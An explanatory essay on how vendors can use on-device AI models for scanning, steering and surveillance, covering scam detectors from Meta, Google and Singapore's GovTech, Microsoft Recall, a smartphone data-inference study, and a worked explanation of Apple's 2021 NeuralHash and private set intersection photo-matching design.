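# On-device AI models as a channel for scanning, steering and surveillance by the vendor

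## Who controls a model that runs on a user's device

An on-device model is a machine-learning model that runs on the user's own phone or computer instead of on a company's servers. The model is a file containing a description of its structure and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Software on the device loads the file, converts a photograph, message or sound into numbers, runs them through the weights and turns the result into a label, transcript, suggested reply or warning. The vendor, the company that supplies and updates the operating system, app or model, chooses the file and can replace it later. This arrangement lets a phone transcribe a call without an internet connection, but it also lets the vendor decide what the software looks for in users' messages and pictures, and what happens after a match.

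*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile models and defences against them, lists privacy, speed and offline use as reasons vendors moved models onto devices. The data need not travel to a server, and the user does not have to wait for one to respond. Vendors also save money, because a company pays for every request it runs in a data centre, whereas a phone's owner has already bought the processor and pays for the electricity.

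Encrypted messaging was another reason, because a service that cannot read its users' messages on its servers can only check them on their phones. GovTech's *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots*, a profile of a staff member at Singapore's government technology agency, says the agency is exploring on-device protection because scams start in encrypted messaging apps, among other places.

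By late 2026 local models were common on expensive phones. Gemini Nano, Google's small model for Android, comes with high-end phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Sony and Sharp, and apps on those phones share it, according to *Gemini Nano、使ってますか？* (ケータイ Watch, 2026), a column in a Japanese mobile phone magazine. The newest version needs recent hardware. In *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, Keverenge (2026) counted only seven phones that supported it in August. In November Google extended its Gemini Intelligence features to more phones, including the Pixel 10 and Motorola's Signature 27, as Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence*.

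*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) describes similar systems from Apple and Microsoft, based on the companies' own documents. Apple offers app developers a local language model, and Microsoft's Recall stores snapshots of a Windows user's screen and indexes them for search. Assistants may draw on even more data. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a data store on the phone that connects a user's emails, messages, calendar entries and activity across apps.

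### From input to report

Scam Alert is an optional WhatsApp feature that Meta (2026) described in August as it began a limited beta test. When a user switches it on, the phone downloads a text classifier that Meta trained on patterns from scam conversations that users had reported. When a message arrives from someone who is not among the user's contacts, the phone decrypts it and passes it to the classifier, which computes the likelihood of a scam from the wording and structure of the conversation.

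The next element is the match threshold, the score or number of matches at which a system acts. With a hypothetical threshold of 90 per cent, the software would seldom warn the user and would miss many scams. Lowering it to 50 per cent would catch more scams but also flag more genuine job offers. Once the threshold is reached, the system acts on the device, in this case by showing a warning in the chat that the other person cannot see. The user can block the sender, report the chat, carry on, or mark the chat as trusted, which stops Scam Alert from flagging it again.

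The last stage is any report to someone other than the user. Meta's design does not automatically report the message or the fact that the model flagged it. Message content reaches Meta only if the user reports the chat or, after marking it as trusted, agrees to share the last five messages received. Phones do send counts of warnings and users' responses. Protected hardware combines these counts across many users and adds random noise before Meta receives a total.

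*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique by fourteen security specialists, describes how a phone can scan for known illegal images. An organisation that may lawfully hold the images, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, computes a perceptual hash of each one, a short code that is the same or nearly the same for similar-looking images. The vendor puts the list of hashes into an ordinary software update. The phone then hashes the user's own pictures and compares the results with the list. Suspect material is likely to go through a second automated scan on a server and then, potentially, to a human reviewer, who may pass it to the police. The user may notice nothing on the device.

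### The place of computation and the control of it

In the WhatsApp example, the content stays on the phone unless the user sends it, but Meta still decided how every stage would work. It chose to have the classifier check messages from strangers but not friends, detect scams, and trigger a warning above a score that Meta set. A later version could check messages from contacts, detect other topics, act at a lower score, hide a message instead of marking it, or notify a third party. Only notifying a third party would send anything off the phone. Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, make the general point that local inference "answers only where computation occurs".

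Chung and Badhe also examined how much an outsider can learn from public documents about four such systems: Apple's local model, Apple's private cloud service for AI requests, Android's Gemini Nano service and Recall's snapshot function. On a scale from 0 to 3, no system scored 3 on any of five measures. One measure covers the control of tools and remote services, including whether the user is notified when they are used, and the documents were inconclusive on it for all four systems. The scores describe documentation, since Chung and Badhe ran no tests on devices. A system may be better than its documentation suggests, but users have to rely mostly on that documentation to judge it.

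*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), another review of attacks and defences, is more optimistic, stating that running a model locally gives users "direct control over both the model and the data". That is true of someone who downloads an open model, picks the version and runs it in software of their choice, but it is a poor description of a model that comes with the operating system. The phone's owner has the file, and a skilled person can often extract it. But Huang and colleagues treat extraction as an attack, and several defences in their survey aim to prevent it by obscuring the model or running it inside isolated hardware. Measures that protect a vendor's property can also keep the phone's owner from finding out what the model does.

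An on-device scanner reduces the work a vendor must do to search users' phones, even though whoever writes the operating system can already read every file on them. Chung and Badhe leave the fully malicious vendor out of their analysis because of this existing power, which would also let the vendor ship a hostile update and forge whatever evidence the user sees. Without a scanner, searching every phone for a certain kind of picture requires new software and a way to hide it. Once a scanner has access to the pictures, Abelson and colleagues argue, a minimal change to its configuration is enough. A user who already knows that the phone checks pictures also has no reason for alarm on noticing it do so.

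### Scanning, steering and surveillance

Scanning is the automatic comparison of a user's content with targets, which may be a list of hashes or a category a model has learned. The term covers the input, the model and the threshold, but not the consequences. Steering is the use of a model's refusals, filters, suggestions or marks to shape what a user sees, writes or can do. Surveillance begins when information derived from a person's content or behaviour reaches someone else and the person did not choose to send it. The information can be a copy of a photograph or a single yes or no.

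By these definitions, Scam Alert scans and mildly steers. By Meta's account it does not surveil anyone, although the totals it collects are a borderline case that depends on the pooling and noise working as described. The scam detection in Google's messaging app, introduced in *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, similarly shows a warning that the user can dismiss. A list of banned words inside an app can steer without reporting anything. According to research cited in *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), such lists are common in popular Chinese mobile games, and the publishers largely maintain them.

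Abelson and colleagues describe Green Dam as a program that was compulsory on PCs sold in China from 2009. Its promoters presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities.

Another person can use a record for surveillance by opening it on the device, even if nothing is ever sent to the vendor. Chung and Badhe mention abuse survivors whose partners can search an assistant's history, employees whose company administers the laptop, and journalists who may have to hand over a local index.

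Client-side scanning means checking content on a user's device against targets that someone else has chosen, usually before encryption or after decryption. Antivirus software also compares files with targets chosen by its maker, and few people mind. Abelson and colleagues distinguish the two by whose interest the check serves: antivirus software protects the user, while the scanning that governments have asked for works against the user. This distinction is sound, but it concerns only purpose, which can't be inferred from the mechanism because the same comparison can trigger a warning to the owner in one version and a notice to the police in the next.

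### Four parties who might use the channel

A vendor may choose to use an on-device model for scanning, steering or surveillance, even without malice. For example, a product team may widen a default, add a category or keep a record for longer, so that the feature does more than users accepted. A legal order may also require the vendor to act. Abelson and colleagues noted in 2021 that the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia already had laws they could use to make companies apply existing scanning techniques to new targets. *Censorship Chokepoints* describes private companies that embed censorship or surveillance code in their software, often because of government pressure.

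An insider is an employee or official who misuses legitimate access, for instance by slipping an extra item into a target list. An intruder breaks in without legitimate access. French and Dutch police did this to EncroChat, a chat app that drug dealers used. They compromised its update server and used it to send out an altered version of the app that made the traffic easy to intercept. An intruder may also be someone the user knows, such as a controlling partner who has the password.

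A safeguard against one party can be worthless against another, so the parties need separate treatment. In the system that counts Scam Alert's warnings, Meta requires several engineers to take part in any change to how the software is built. This restrains a rogue employee but does not limit what Meta itself can decide. Google's AISeal, as Ang and Jiang describe it, keeps an assistant's data in isolated hardware and is designed to protect it even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system. That is a serious defense against an intruder, but it offers little protection against the companies that supply the software running in that hardware, or against a court that can give those companies orders.

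### What end-to-end encryption does and does not cover

End-to-end encryption allows only the sender and the recipient to read a message. As Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, messages in WhatsApp, iMessage or Signal pass through the platform's servers. The sender's device scrambles the text into ciphertext, the servers pass it on, and the recipient's device unscrambles it with a secret key that the platform cannot access. A data breach, a curious employee or a government request to the platform would therefore expose only ciphertext.

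The guarantee means that nobody else may learn anything about a message's content, not even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. The formal definition exempts only the message's length. The guarantee does not cover who writes to whom, or when.

A scanner on the phone reads messages before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted. It breaks no key, and every message still crosses the network as ciphertext, so supporters of client-side scanning can truthfully say that the encryption remains intact. But if the phone notifies the platform whenever a message matches targeted content, the platform learns something about that message, and it also learns that messages without a notice did not match. End-to-end encryption is meant to keep the platform from learning this kind of information, which is why Abelson and colleagues call the encryption "moot" once a scan for targeted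 content has taken place.

Their verdict applies to systems that report results to a third party. If the result stays with the user, no third party learns anything and the guarantee still holds. Knodel and colleagues therefore advise services that add AI features to encrypted messaging to process content on the user's device whenever possible, and generally to leave AI assistants off until the user opts in.

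*On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) presents a project of Google DeepMind and Singapore's GovTech in which small local models detect scams in private chats without sending data to the cloud. Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* covers a Singaporean app that checks WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS messages on the phone. The app relies on the phone's notifications, where the text of an encrypted message can appear in readable form, so it does not need to be built into the messaging app. If the messages are processed only on the phone, as promised, the encryption still serves its purpose, but the user cannot tell from the on-screen warnings whether that promise is kept.

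Meta itself asks how anyone could verify that its model identifies only potential scams, and in response it offers published weights, a public record of model versions and logs inside the app. To avoid relying on the vendor's word, a user would need to be able to check several things, any of which an update can change overnight: which messages and pictures go in, what the model or list responds to, whether other people received the same one, where the threshold is set, what the device does after a match, and what data leaves the device and who receives it.

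## Warning, blocking and reporting

When a detector finds a match, the software around it can warn the user, block an action, save a record on the device, or tell someone else. Suppose a model estimates a 97 per cent chance that a message asking for a banking code is a scam. The phone could show a warning above the message, hide the message, log it, or forward it to a bank's fraud department. The model does the same computation in all four cases.

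Reporting to someone else is surveillance unless the user chooses to report. A local record can lead to surveillance if another person opens it. A warning or a block is not surveillance if nobody else learns about it. Features often combine several of these outcomes, so some are harder to classify than they seem from their descriptions.

### Warnings in calls and chats

Google's scam detection for calls runs in the background of calls that could be scams. When a scam is highly likely, the phone alerts the user with a notification, a sound and a vibration, according to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*. The user can tap "Not a scam" or "End call", and can switch the feature off for one call or for all of them. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a user named Majik who hung up after such a warning, checked the bank's app and found no fraudulent charge. One customer's story on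 a company blog is weak evidence that the warnings work in general, but it illustrates their purpose, which is to interrupt the pressure scammers rely on and give the victim time to check.

The version for text messages keeps checking as a conversation develops, because many scams begin with harmless small talk. After a September 2026 update for Pixel phones, Google's keyboard can also show US users a "Likely scam" warning while they write a reply, according to Ubergizmo's *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams* (2026). A keyboard is a more sensitive place for a detector than a single messaging app, because it handles what the user types in almost every app.

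All of these features warn users, and Google describes them as running on the phone. But in October, Google announced an optional setting in its messaging app that uses larger Gemini models to judge a sender's intent. According to InternetUA's *Gemini тепер розпізнаватиме шахрайські повідомлення на Android* (2026), these models run on Google's servers, in a protected environment that Google says even its own staff cannot access. A separate check of links still runs on the phone.

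The user who turns on this setting has chosen to send the messages, but the people who wrote them have not. For end-to-end encrypted messages, Knodel and colleagues accept remote processing only if no third party can see or use the content without breaking encryption, and if the content is used only to fulfil that user's requests. If Google's description is accurate, its processing meets the first condition. The user sees the same result as before, but now has to trust a data centre as well as a phone.

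### The Singapore scam detector

In October 2026, Google DeepMind and Singapore's GovTech announced a detector that runs on the phone so that it can check encrypted messages. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, presented this as a way to both strengthen protection and preserve privacy (Siew, 2026, *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams*).

The detector works in two stages, according to Punto Informatico's *Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone*. To save battery, a light program first screens incoming messages for suspicious signs. If it finds any, a specialised version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, analyses a longer stretch of the conversation. It looks for manipulation, such as impersonation or unusual requests, rather than for single words or links. A fake recruiter, for instance, may chat normally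 for days before asking for a processing fee. Google and GovTech trained the model on anonymised scam reports and information about local methods, without using citizens' private conversations. According to Siew, they intend to keep training it as scammers change tactics, so within a year users will have a different model from the one they installed.

GovTech released the detector in November as a beta app, AntiScam Pango. Its alerts explain why a message seems suspicious. Radar Digital reports that the app does not block or delete messages, and that the text of a message leaves the phone only if the user files a report. Some technical data may also leave the phone, as may usage information if the user separately agrees. The detector misses messages that produce no notification and recognises mainly scams in English. Wong (2026) reports in *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications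 to flag suspicious conversations* that GovTech is also exploring whether to build the app's functions into an existing anti-scam service. A merger would be a good time to check whether the reporting rules have changed.

The published evidence on accuracy is thin. Posttoday's *สิงค์โปร์จับมือ Google พัฒนาโมเดล AI ตรวจจับสแกมเมอร์ผ่านข้อความ* (2026) gives a figure of 89 per cent without explaining what it measures. It could be the share of scams the detector catches, the share of its warnings that are right, or the share of all test conversations it classifies correctly. A detector could do well on one measure and badly on another. Punto Informatico noted at the October announcement that Google had given no detailed figures on effectiveness or false alarms.

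Academic work on such detectors has a similar gap. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) presents a system that caught every scam in the LoveFraud02 collection. The collection contains only scams, so a program that flagged every conversation would have achieved the same result, and the paper notes that the test does not measure false alarms. On a second benchmark the system was 97.8 per cent accurate, with a confidence interval from 95.4 to 99.0 per cent. The corresponding error rate of 1 to 4.6 per cent, though small for a laboratory test, is very large for a system that reads everyone's messages.

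### Blocking

Blocking takes the decision away from the user. In Brazil, Android now checks incoming calls that appear to come from a bank, hangs up if the caller fails the check, and tells the user afterwards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). InternetUA reports that, according to Google, Android has stopped more than three million such calls since June. In Singapore, a fraud check on apps has blocked more than 3.3 million attempts to install potentially malicious software on over 770,000 devices, according to Siew.

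All of these blocks can happen without a person listening to a call or looking through a phone. But Google could publish the totals only if some record of the blocks reached the company or its partners. The record may be a bare count, like the pooled totals from WhatsApp's Scam Alert, or it may identify each device. Only a record that identifies devices would be surveillance of a particular user, and the totals alone don't show which kind was collected.

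Mistakes also do more harm when a phone blocks something than when it only warns. A user can ignore a mistaken warning, but if the phone cuts off a genuine call from the bank, the user has to find out what the call was about. Blocking can also control people very effectively without reporting anything to anyone. A phone that prevents its user from taking, sending or viewing a certain kind of picture, as the British government wants for nude images on children's phones, enforces a rule even if no picture or report leaves the phone.

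### Communication Safety and the notice to parents

Apple removed the reporting function from Communication Safety before releasing it. The company announced the feature in August 2021, alongside a separate plan to match photos against a list of known abuse images. A model on the phone checks pictures that a child sends or receives in the Messages app and blurs those it classifies as sexually explicit. The child sees a warning and can choose whether to continue. Under the original plan, parents of children aged 12 and under could have had the phone notify them if the child continued, and the warning would have told the child this beforehand.

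Critics objected that telling a parent is not always safe. A notification could out a gay or transgender child to a hostile family. It could also reveal information about the other child in the conversation, whose own parents had not agreed to the feature. Apple removed the notification before releasing the feature in December 2021 and instead let the child choose to message a trusted adult.

The original plan would have been surveillance by the definition used here, even though neither Apple nor the police would have learned anything. The child would have been warned in advance, but could have avoided the report only by leaving the picture unopened or unsent. That doesn't settle whether the plan was wrong, since parents have an authority over a ten-year-old that a phone company lacks. But "the images stay on the device" was an incomplete answer to the critics, because the parents would still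 have learned a sensitive fact about the child.

Apple kept the classifier when it dropped the notice, which suggests that a vendor can separate detection from reporting. Apple later extended the checks to videos, offered adults an optional version, and in 2025 added an intervention in FaceTime calls when nudity appears. Google's messaging app can similarly blur nude pictures, using an Android component called SafetyCore.

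### Recall and the local record

Microsoft's Recall saves a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, whether or not anything triggers a match. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for a new class of Windows PCs with AI processors. The snapshots are searchable and are meant to help users find a document or web page they remember only vaguely. Microsoft stressed that the snapshots stayed on the PC.

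Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, examined preview versions of Recall and found that it stored the text it extracted from the screen in an ordinary database file. Malware running under the user's account could copy that file. A thief who previously had to wait for a victim to open an email or a bank statement could now collect weeks of past activity at once. Recall also preserved temporary content, such as disappearing messages, without giving their senders a choice.

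In June 2024 Microsoft made Recall opt-in and postponed its release. The redesign it described in September encrypts the snapshots, ties the keys to the PC's security chip and processes the data in an isolated area of memory. Users must confirm their identity through Windows Hello, the system's face, fingerprint or PIN check, before they can search the snapshots. They can exclude apps and websites or remove Recall, and a filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft began the general release in April 2025.

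These changes substantially improved protection against malware, but they protect less against anyone who knows the PIN or can make the owner unlock the machine. The user also cannot consent on behalf of everyone whose words appear on the screen. In May 2025 Signal, the encrypted messaging service, made its Windows app block screenshots by default because Windows gave app developers no dedicated way to keep their content out of Recall.

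### What a model can infer from ordinary phone data

A record or a report can reveal things the user never wrote down, because a language model can infer them from its contents. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* with an app called Priva-See. They recruited 465 adults in the United States, who installed the app on their own phones and gave it access to their photos, contacts, calendar entries and location, and on iPhones also to their reminders.

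The app collected ten photos, the current location, and up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders. It favoured photos likely to be sensitive, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private". It then uploaded the material to a university computing cluster, where two open Llama models analysed it for clues about health, politics, relationships and habits. A further step selected the five inferences that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate, and the participants rated them.

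Participants rated 48.8 per cent of the inferences as accurate, 16.7 per cent as somewhat accurate and 17.8 per cent as extremely inaccurate. Most of the inferences concerned everyday matters such as location (24.7 per cent) and finances (17.4 per cent), but 8.5 per cent were about medical conditions and 4.5 per cent about religion. The system correctly inferred one participant's attention disorder and the drug taken for it. In another case, it inferred a possible pregnancy from an ultrasound appointment in a calendar. Many inferences also concerned relatives or friends, who had not agreed to take part.

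Radway and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound, because a large company would have more data and computing power. This is plausible, but the figures are also biased upward, because the system showed participants its best five guesses, and some were so general that many people would agree with them, such as "You are a homeowner with a moderate to high income level." The study provides some evidence that half of such a system's conclusions are true, but stronger evidence that it can draw some conclusions about many people that are both intrusive and correct.

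After seeing the results, participants were less comfortable giving apps access to their data, especially their photos, and 52 per cent said they would change how they grant permissions. They were comfortable with 66 per cent of the accurate inferences but only 27 per cent of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant, whose income the model had overestimated, did not want the tax authorities to make the same mistake.

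The models in this study ran on powerful servers and were far larger than those on a phone, so the results do not measure what today's local models can infer. But if a phone could draw such conclusions itself, it could send one line stating that the user is probably pregnant, without uploading any photos or calendar entries. The promise that personal data stays on the device would still be true of that data, but it would not protect the user. The same ability could also help users, and Radway and colleagues recommend that phones run local models to point out newly created sensitive items, such as a photo of a medical bill, and suggest hiding them.

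### The dispute over Google's call scanning

Google first announced its call detector in May 2024, and an argument about it began within days. The technology site TechCrunch quoted criticism from the cryptographer Matthew Green, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik and the legal scholar Michael Veale. Nadim Kobeissi, also a cryptographer, replied in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024).

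According to Kobeissi, Green expected a technology with benign beginnings to expand into more invasive monitoring. Green also imagined a future in which service providers would refuse to carry a user's data without a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that would show that the data had passed a scan and reveal nothing else. Olejnik welcomed the protection against scams but warned that others could repurpose the capability for social surveillance. Veale warned that legislators could abuse it, at a time when the European Union was debating proposals that could make client-side scanning compulsory. The critics regarded software that can listen to a call and recognise a type of conversation as surveillance infrastructure, whatever its original purpose.

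Kobeissi had lobbied against Apple's photo-matching plan in 2021 and opposed laws that would require messaging apps to scan. On this view, Apple's plan was dangerous because its design included reports to Apple and the police from the start. Google's detector had no such function. Phones had sorted photos by face for years, and mail programs had scanned emails for spam for decades, without causing alarm. Kobeissi called Green's argument a slippery slope and asked for concrete evidence that Google or anyone else planned to repurpose the model.

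Both sides can accept that a detector that sends nothing reveals nothing to Google. They disagree about whether the system can be relied on not to report. Kobeissi treats reporting as a separate decision, which people can oppose when someone proposes it. The critics assume that the hard part is building the detector and getting people used to it, and that a vendor or legislator can then easily add reporting without the user's consent.

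Kobeissi's argument is the stronger one about the 2024 feature itself. If all software that monitors communications locally is surveillance infrastructure, then so is a spam filter, and the term loses most of its use. But the comparison is limited, because a spam filter sorts mail that is usually already on a provider's server, whereas a call detector analyses speech that would otherwise leave no text behind. Green's scenario shows another weakness in judging a system only by whether it sends reports. The provider receives no report about anyone's content, yet users can send only what passes the scan.

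Kobeissi also offered the defence only for a model that was "truly completely local". Google's new optional check for text messages doesn't qualify, because it uses Gemini on a server. The feature still only warns, and the user has to switch it on, so it isn't the expansion the critics predicted. But it does illustrate that where the computation runs is a product decision, which can change within two years.

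### The same error rate with two outcomes

A hypothetical service can illustrate the effect of adding a report. It carries a billion messages a day, of which 100,000, or one in 10,000, come from scammers. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the scam messages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. A two-stage system could reach that 0.1 per cent if its light first stage passed 5 per cent of innocent messages to a larger model, which wrongly flagged 2 per cent of those.

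The detector then flags 90,000 scam messages and about a million innocent ones every day, so only one flag in twelve is right. It classifies 99.9 per cent of innocent messages correctly, but innocent messages far outnumber scams.

If a match only triggers a warning, the million errors are a nuisance spread over many people. A user who receives 50 messages a day sees a false warning about once every 20 days, and can usually clear it up in seconds by recognising the sender or asking a question. But people who see too many false warnings start to ignore the real ones. GovTech acknowledges that false positives erode trust in a system. Commsrisk, a site about risks in the telecoms industry, similarly argued that false alarms could damage the credibility of Google's call alerts from the outset, because a phone that suddenly sounds an alarm and vibrates will frighten people.

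If the same detector reports each match instead, it sends a million innocent messages a day to someone else. The user with 50 messages a day has about 18 innocent ones reported in a year, possibly without knowing. If a reviewer needs one minute per message, the service needs about 2,270 people working eight hours a day without a break to check every flagged message. They would spend eleven-twelfths of that time reading private messages that broke no rule. A debt adviser or a bank employee, whose ordinary work involves messages about money and urgent payments, would probably have messages reported far more often than other users.

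A stricter threshold would reduce the harm, but it would also miss more scams. Even at one false match per million innocent messages, the service would report about 1,000 innocent messages a day, or 365,000 a year. Turning a warning system into a reporting system therefore requires little new code but much higher accuracy. This partly supports Kobeissi's view that reporting is a separate decision, though the accuracy problem would not stop a government willing to accept the false reports.

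## Apple's 2021 design for matching photos against a secret list

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to compare users' photos with a list of known child abuse images and report people who had collections of them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Apple later withdrew the plan, but it had already published enough detail about the design for outsiders to check much of the reasoning. To keep false reports rare, Apple planned to look only for copies of pictures that child protection organisations already had, and to learn nothing about an account's matches until there were about 30 of them.

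### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. Software companies publish cryptographic hashes so that users can check a download. If even one bit of the file has changed, the code is very different, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. Two people who compute the same code can be confident that they have the same file.

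This sensitivity makes a cryptographic hash a poor tool for finding copies of a picture. Messaging apps compress photos, websites resize them, and people crop them. Each step changes most of the numbers in the file, although the picture looks the same to a person. Matching against a list of cryptographic hashes would therefore find exact copies of a file but miss almost all altered ones.

A perceptual hash preserves the rough appearance of a picture and discards the rest. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* describes the usual steps: shrink the picture, convert it to grey, process the remaining pixels and turn the result into bits. Suppose the software shrinks a holiday photo to 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 64 brightness values. It writes a 1 for every pixel that is brighter than the average and a 0 for every other pixel. If someone brightens the whole photo a little, the average rises too, so few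 of the 64 bits change. The hash of a different scene would differ in many more bits.

The software compares two codes by counting the positions in which they differ, and someone has to decide how many differences still count as a match. According to *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (Chen, Gan and Yu, 2024), a hash that tolerates more kinds of change will recognise more altered copies, but it is also more likely to give two unrelated pictures the same code.

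Technology companies have long used perceptual hashes to find known abuse images. One example is Microsoft's PhotoDNA (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023). According to a security review by Apple (2021), NCMEC has to supply the hashes because it is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States allowed to possess the images.

The method can find only images that are on the list, so it misses newly made abuse images. A parent's photo of a toddler in the bath should not match either, but a classifier trained to recognise nudity, like the one in Communication Safety, might well flag it.

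### NeuralHash

Apple's own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, uses a neural network instead of a fixed procedure. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and described how it works. The software resizes a picture to 360 by 360 pixels and runs it through the network, which has 1.8 million weights and produces 128 numbers summarising the picture's visual features. Apple trained the network to produce similar numbers for altered copies of one image and dissimilar numbers for different images.

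NeuralHash then turns the 128 numbers into 96 bits. It treats the numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 128-dimensional space, which it divides with 96 fixed planes. Each bit records which side of one plane the point is on. Similarly, three straight lines drawn across a flat map could give every point on the map a three-digit code. Points close together would usually share a code, but a point right beside a line would get a different one if it moved slightly across the line.

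PhotoDNA gives altered copies of an image similar hashes, whereas NeuralHash is meant to give them identical ones (Caudill, 2021). Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a colour photo and its black-and-white version, which have the same NeuralHash. Apple needed identical hashes because its private matching method can test only whether two hashes are equal. The system therefore misses a copy if even one of the hash's 96 bits changes. The computer vision researcher David Forsyth, whose assessment Apple published, described the rate of missed images as "moderate" (Forsyth (2021), in *Apple's CSAM detection technology*).

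### The blinded list and the private match

Apple wanted to learn which of a user's photos were on the list without learning anything about the others. It also wanted to keep the list secret from users, since anyone who could read it could work out which abuse images would go undetected. Apple met both requirements with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items their sets have in common without revealing the rest. In Apple's version, only Apple learns which items match.

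*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) explains the protocol. Apple blinds each hash on the list by combining it with a secret number, α, that never leaves the company. It puts the results into a table, fills the empty positions with random values and sends the table to every phone in an operating system update. Without α, a phone's owner cannot recover the hashes or tell a real entry from a random one.

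When a photo is about to go to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, the phone computes its NeuralHash, y, which also determines where to look in the table. Call the entry at that position P. The phone then picks two fresh random numbers, β and γ, and computes two values:

Q = β·H(y) + γ·G

S = β·P + γ·L

Here H(y) is a mathematical form of the photo's hash, G is a public constant, and L is α·G, which Apple includes with the table. The phone derives a key from S, encrypts some data with it, and sends Apple the encrypted data and Q, but not S.

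Apple multiplies Q by its secret α. If the table entry was computed from the photo's hash, then P equals α·H(y), the product α·Q equals S, and Apple has the key. With any other photo, the product is a useless random value.

An example with small whole numbers shows why. Let α be 5, G be 1 and H(y) be 7, so that L is 5 and a matching entry P is 35. If the phone picks β = 2 and γ = 3, then Q is 17 and S is 85. Apple computes 5 × 17, which is also 85. If the entry belonged to a different picture with the value 8, P would be 40 and S would be 95, so Apple's 85 would not open the lock. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find α by division. The real protocol uses points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication. It also checks two table positions for each photo instead of one.

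The phone goes through the same steps for every photo and gets no result back. Under Apple's design, the company could learn of a match but the user could not. WhatsApp's Scam Alert does the reverse, showing the outcome to the user and not to the company.

The check applied only to photos being uploaded to iCloud. Apple stressed that the feature could not act on other pictures and that turning off iCloud Photos would stop it. Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a technical explanation from the week after the announcement, objected that this limit was Apple's choice, because the method does not require an upload. Both statements are correct, but Apple's holds only as long as the company does not change the software. The same article described the plan as puzzling, because iCloud photos were not end-to-end encrypted and Apple could have scanned them on its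 servers. One possible explanation was that Apple intended to add that encryption later and wanted an answer ready about abuse images.

### Vouchers and the threshold

Apple called the locked data that accompanies each photo a safety voucher. It has two layers of encryption. A match opens the outer layer, but the inner layer stays locked with a key that only the user's phone has. The inner layer holds the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy.

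Each voucher also contains one share of that inner key. The phone creates the shares by threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a set number of shares reveals it and any smaller number reveals nothing. For a threshold of two, the phone could choose a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the secret number, and put a different point from the line into each voucher. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one voucher reveals nothing about the secret. Two points determine the line and therefore the number. For higher thresholds, the phone uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

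Apple can reach a share of the key only by opening a voucher's outer layer, so photos not on the list contribute no shares. Once the account has enough matches, Apple can rebuild the key and open the inner layer of all the matching vouchers, while the other vouchers stay closed.

Apple could still count how many outer layers it had opened and so see that an account had, say, 12 matches. To hide the exact count, phones would replace some real vouchers with synthetic ones, which look like matches but contain no picture and no valid share. Apple could tell the synthetic vouchers from real matches only after the real matches had passed the threshold.

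### From matches to a report

Once an account passed the match threshold, Apple's servers would run a second, independent perceptual hash on the low-resolution copies to reject harmless pictures that someone had altered to produce a false NeuralHash match. When researchers extracted NeuralHash and produced such collisions, Apple replied that the second algorithm was not public, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Secrecy makes the check harder to defeat, but it also kept independent researchers from testing how well it worked.

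An Apple employee would then look at the copies. If they showed child abuse, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal to have the account restored. Apple emphasised that no report would go out automatically, and that reviewers would judge what a picture showed instead of confirming that it was on the list. Reviewers could not have confirmed a match anyway, because Apple did not have the original images.

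A false alarm would therefore seldom lead to a police investigation, but an Apple employee would still have looked at about 30 of an innocent person's photos without the person's knowledge.

### Apple's error figures

Apple tested NeuralHash by comparing 100 million photos that were not abuse images with NCMEC's hashes, and found three false matches. It found none in a separate test with about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. For its calculations, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photos. It then set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. *Expanded Protections for Children* gives that as the chance per year. If that figure is right, a service with a billion accounts would wrongly flag one of them about every thousand years.

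Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million and describes this as a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. The large test found three errors in 100 million photos, or one in 33 million, so the actual factor is about 33, which is still a comfortable margin for photos like those tested. The smaller test is less reassuring, because zero errors in 500,000 pictures is compatible with a true rate of up to six per million, six times what Apple assumed, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Pornography was a sensible category to test, because those are the harmless pictures one would most expect to resemble the images on the list.

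The error rate also depends on the length of the list. If the list doubles in length, a harmless photo is roughly twice as likely to match a hash by accident. Apple did not publish the number of hashes in its test.

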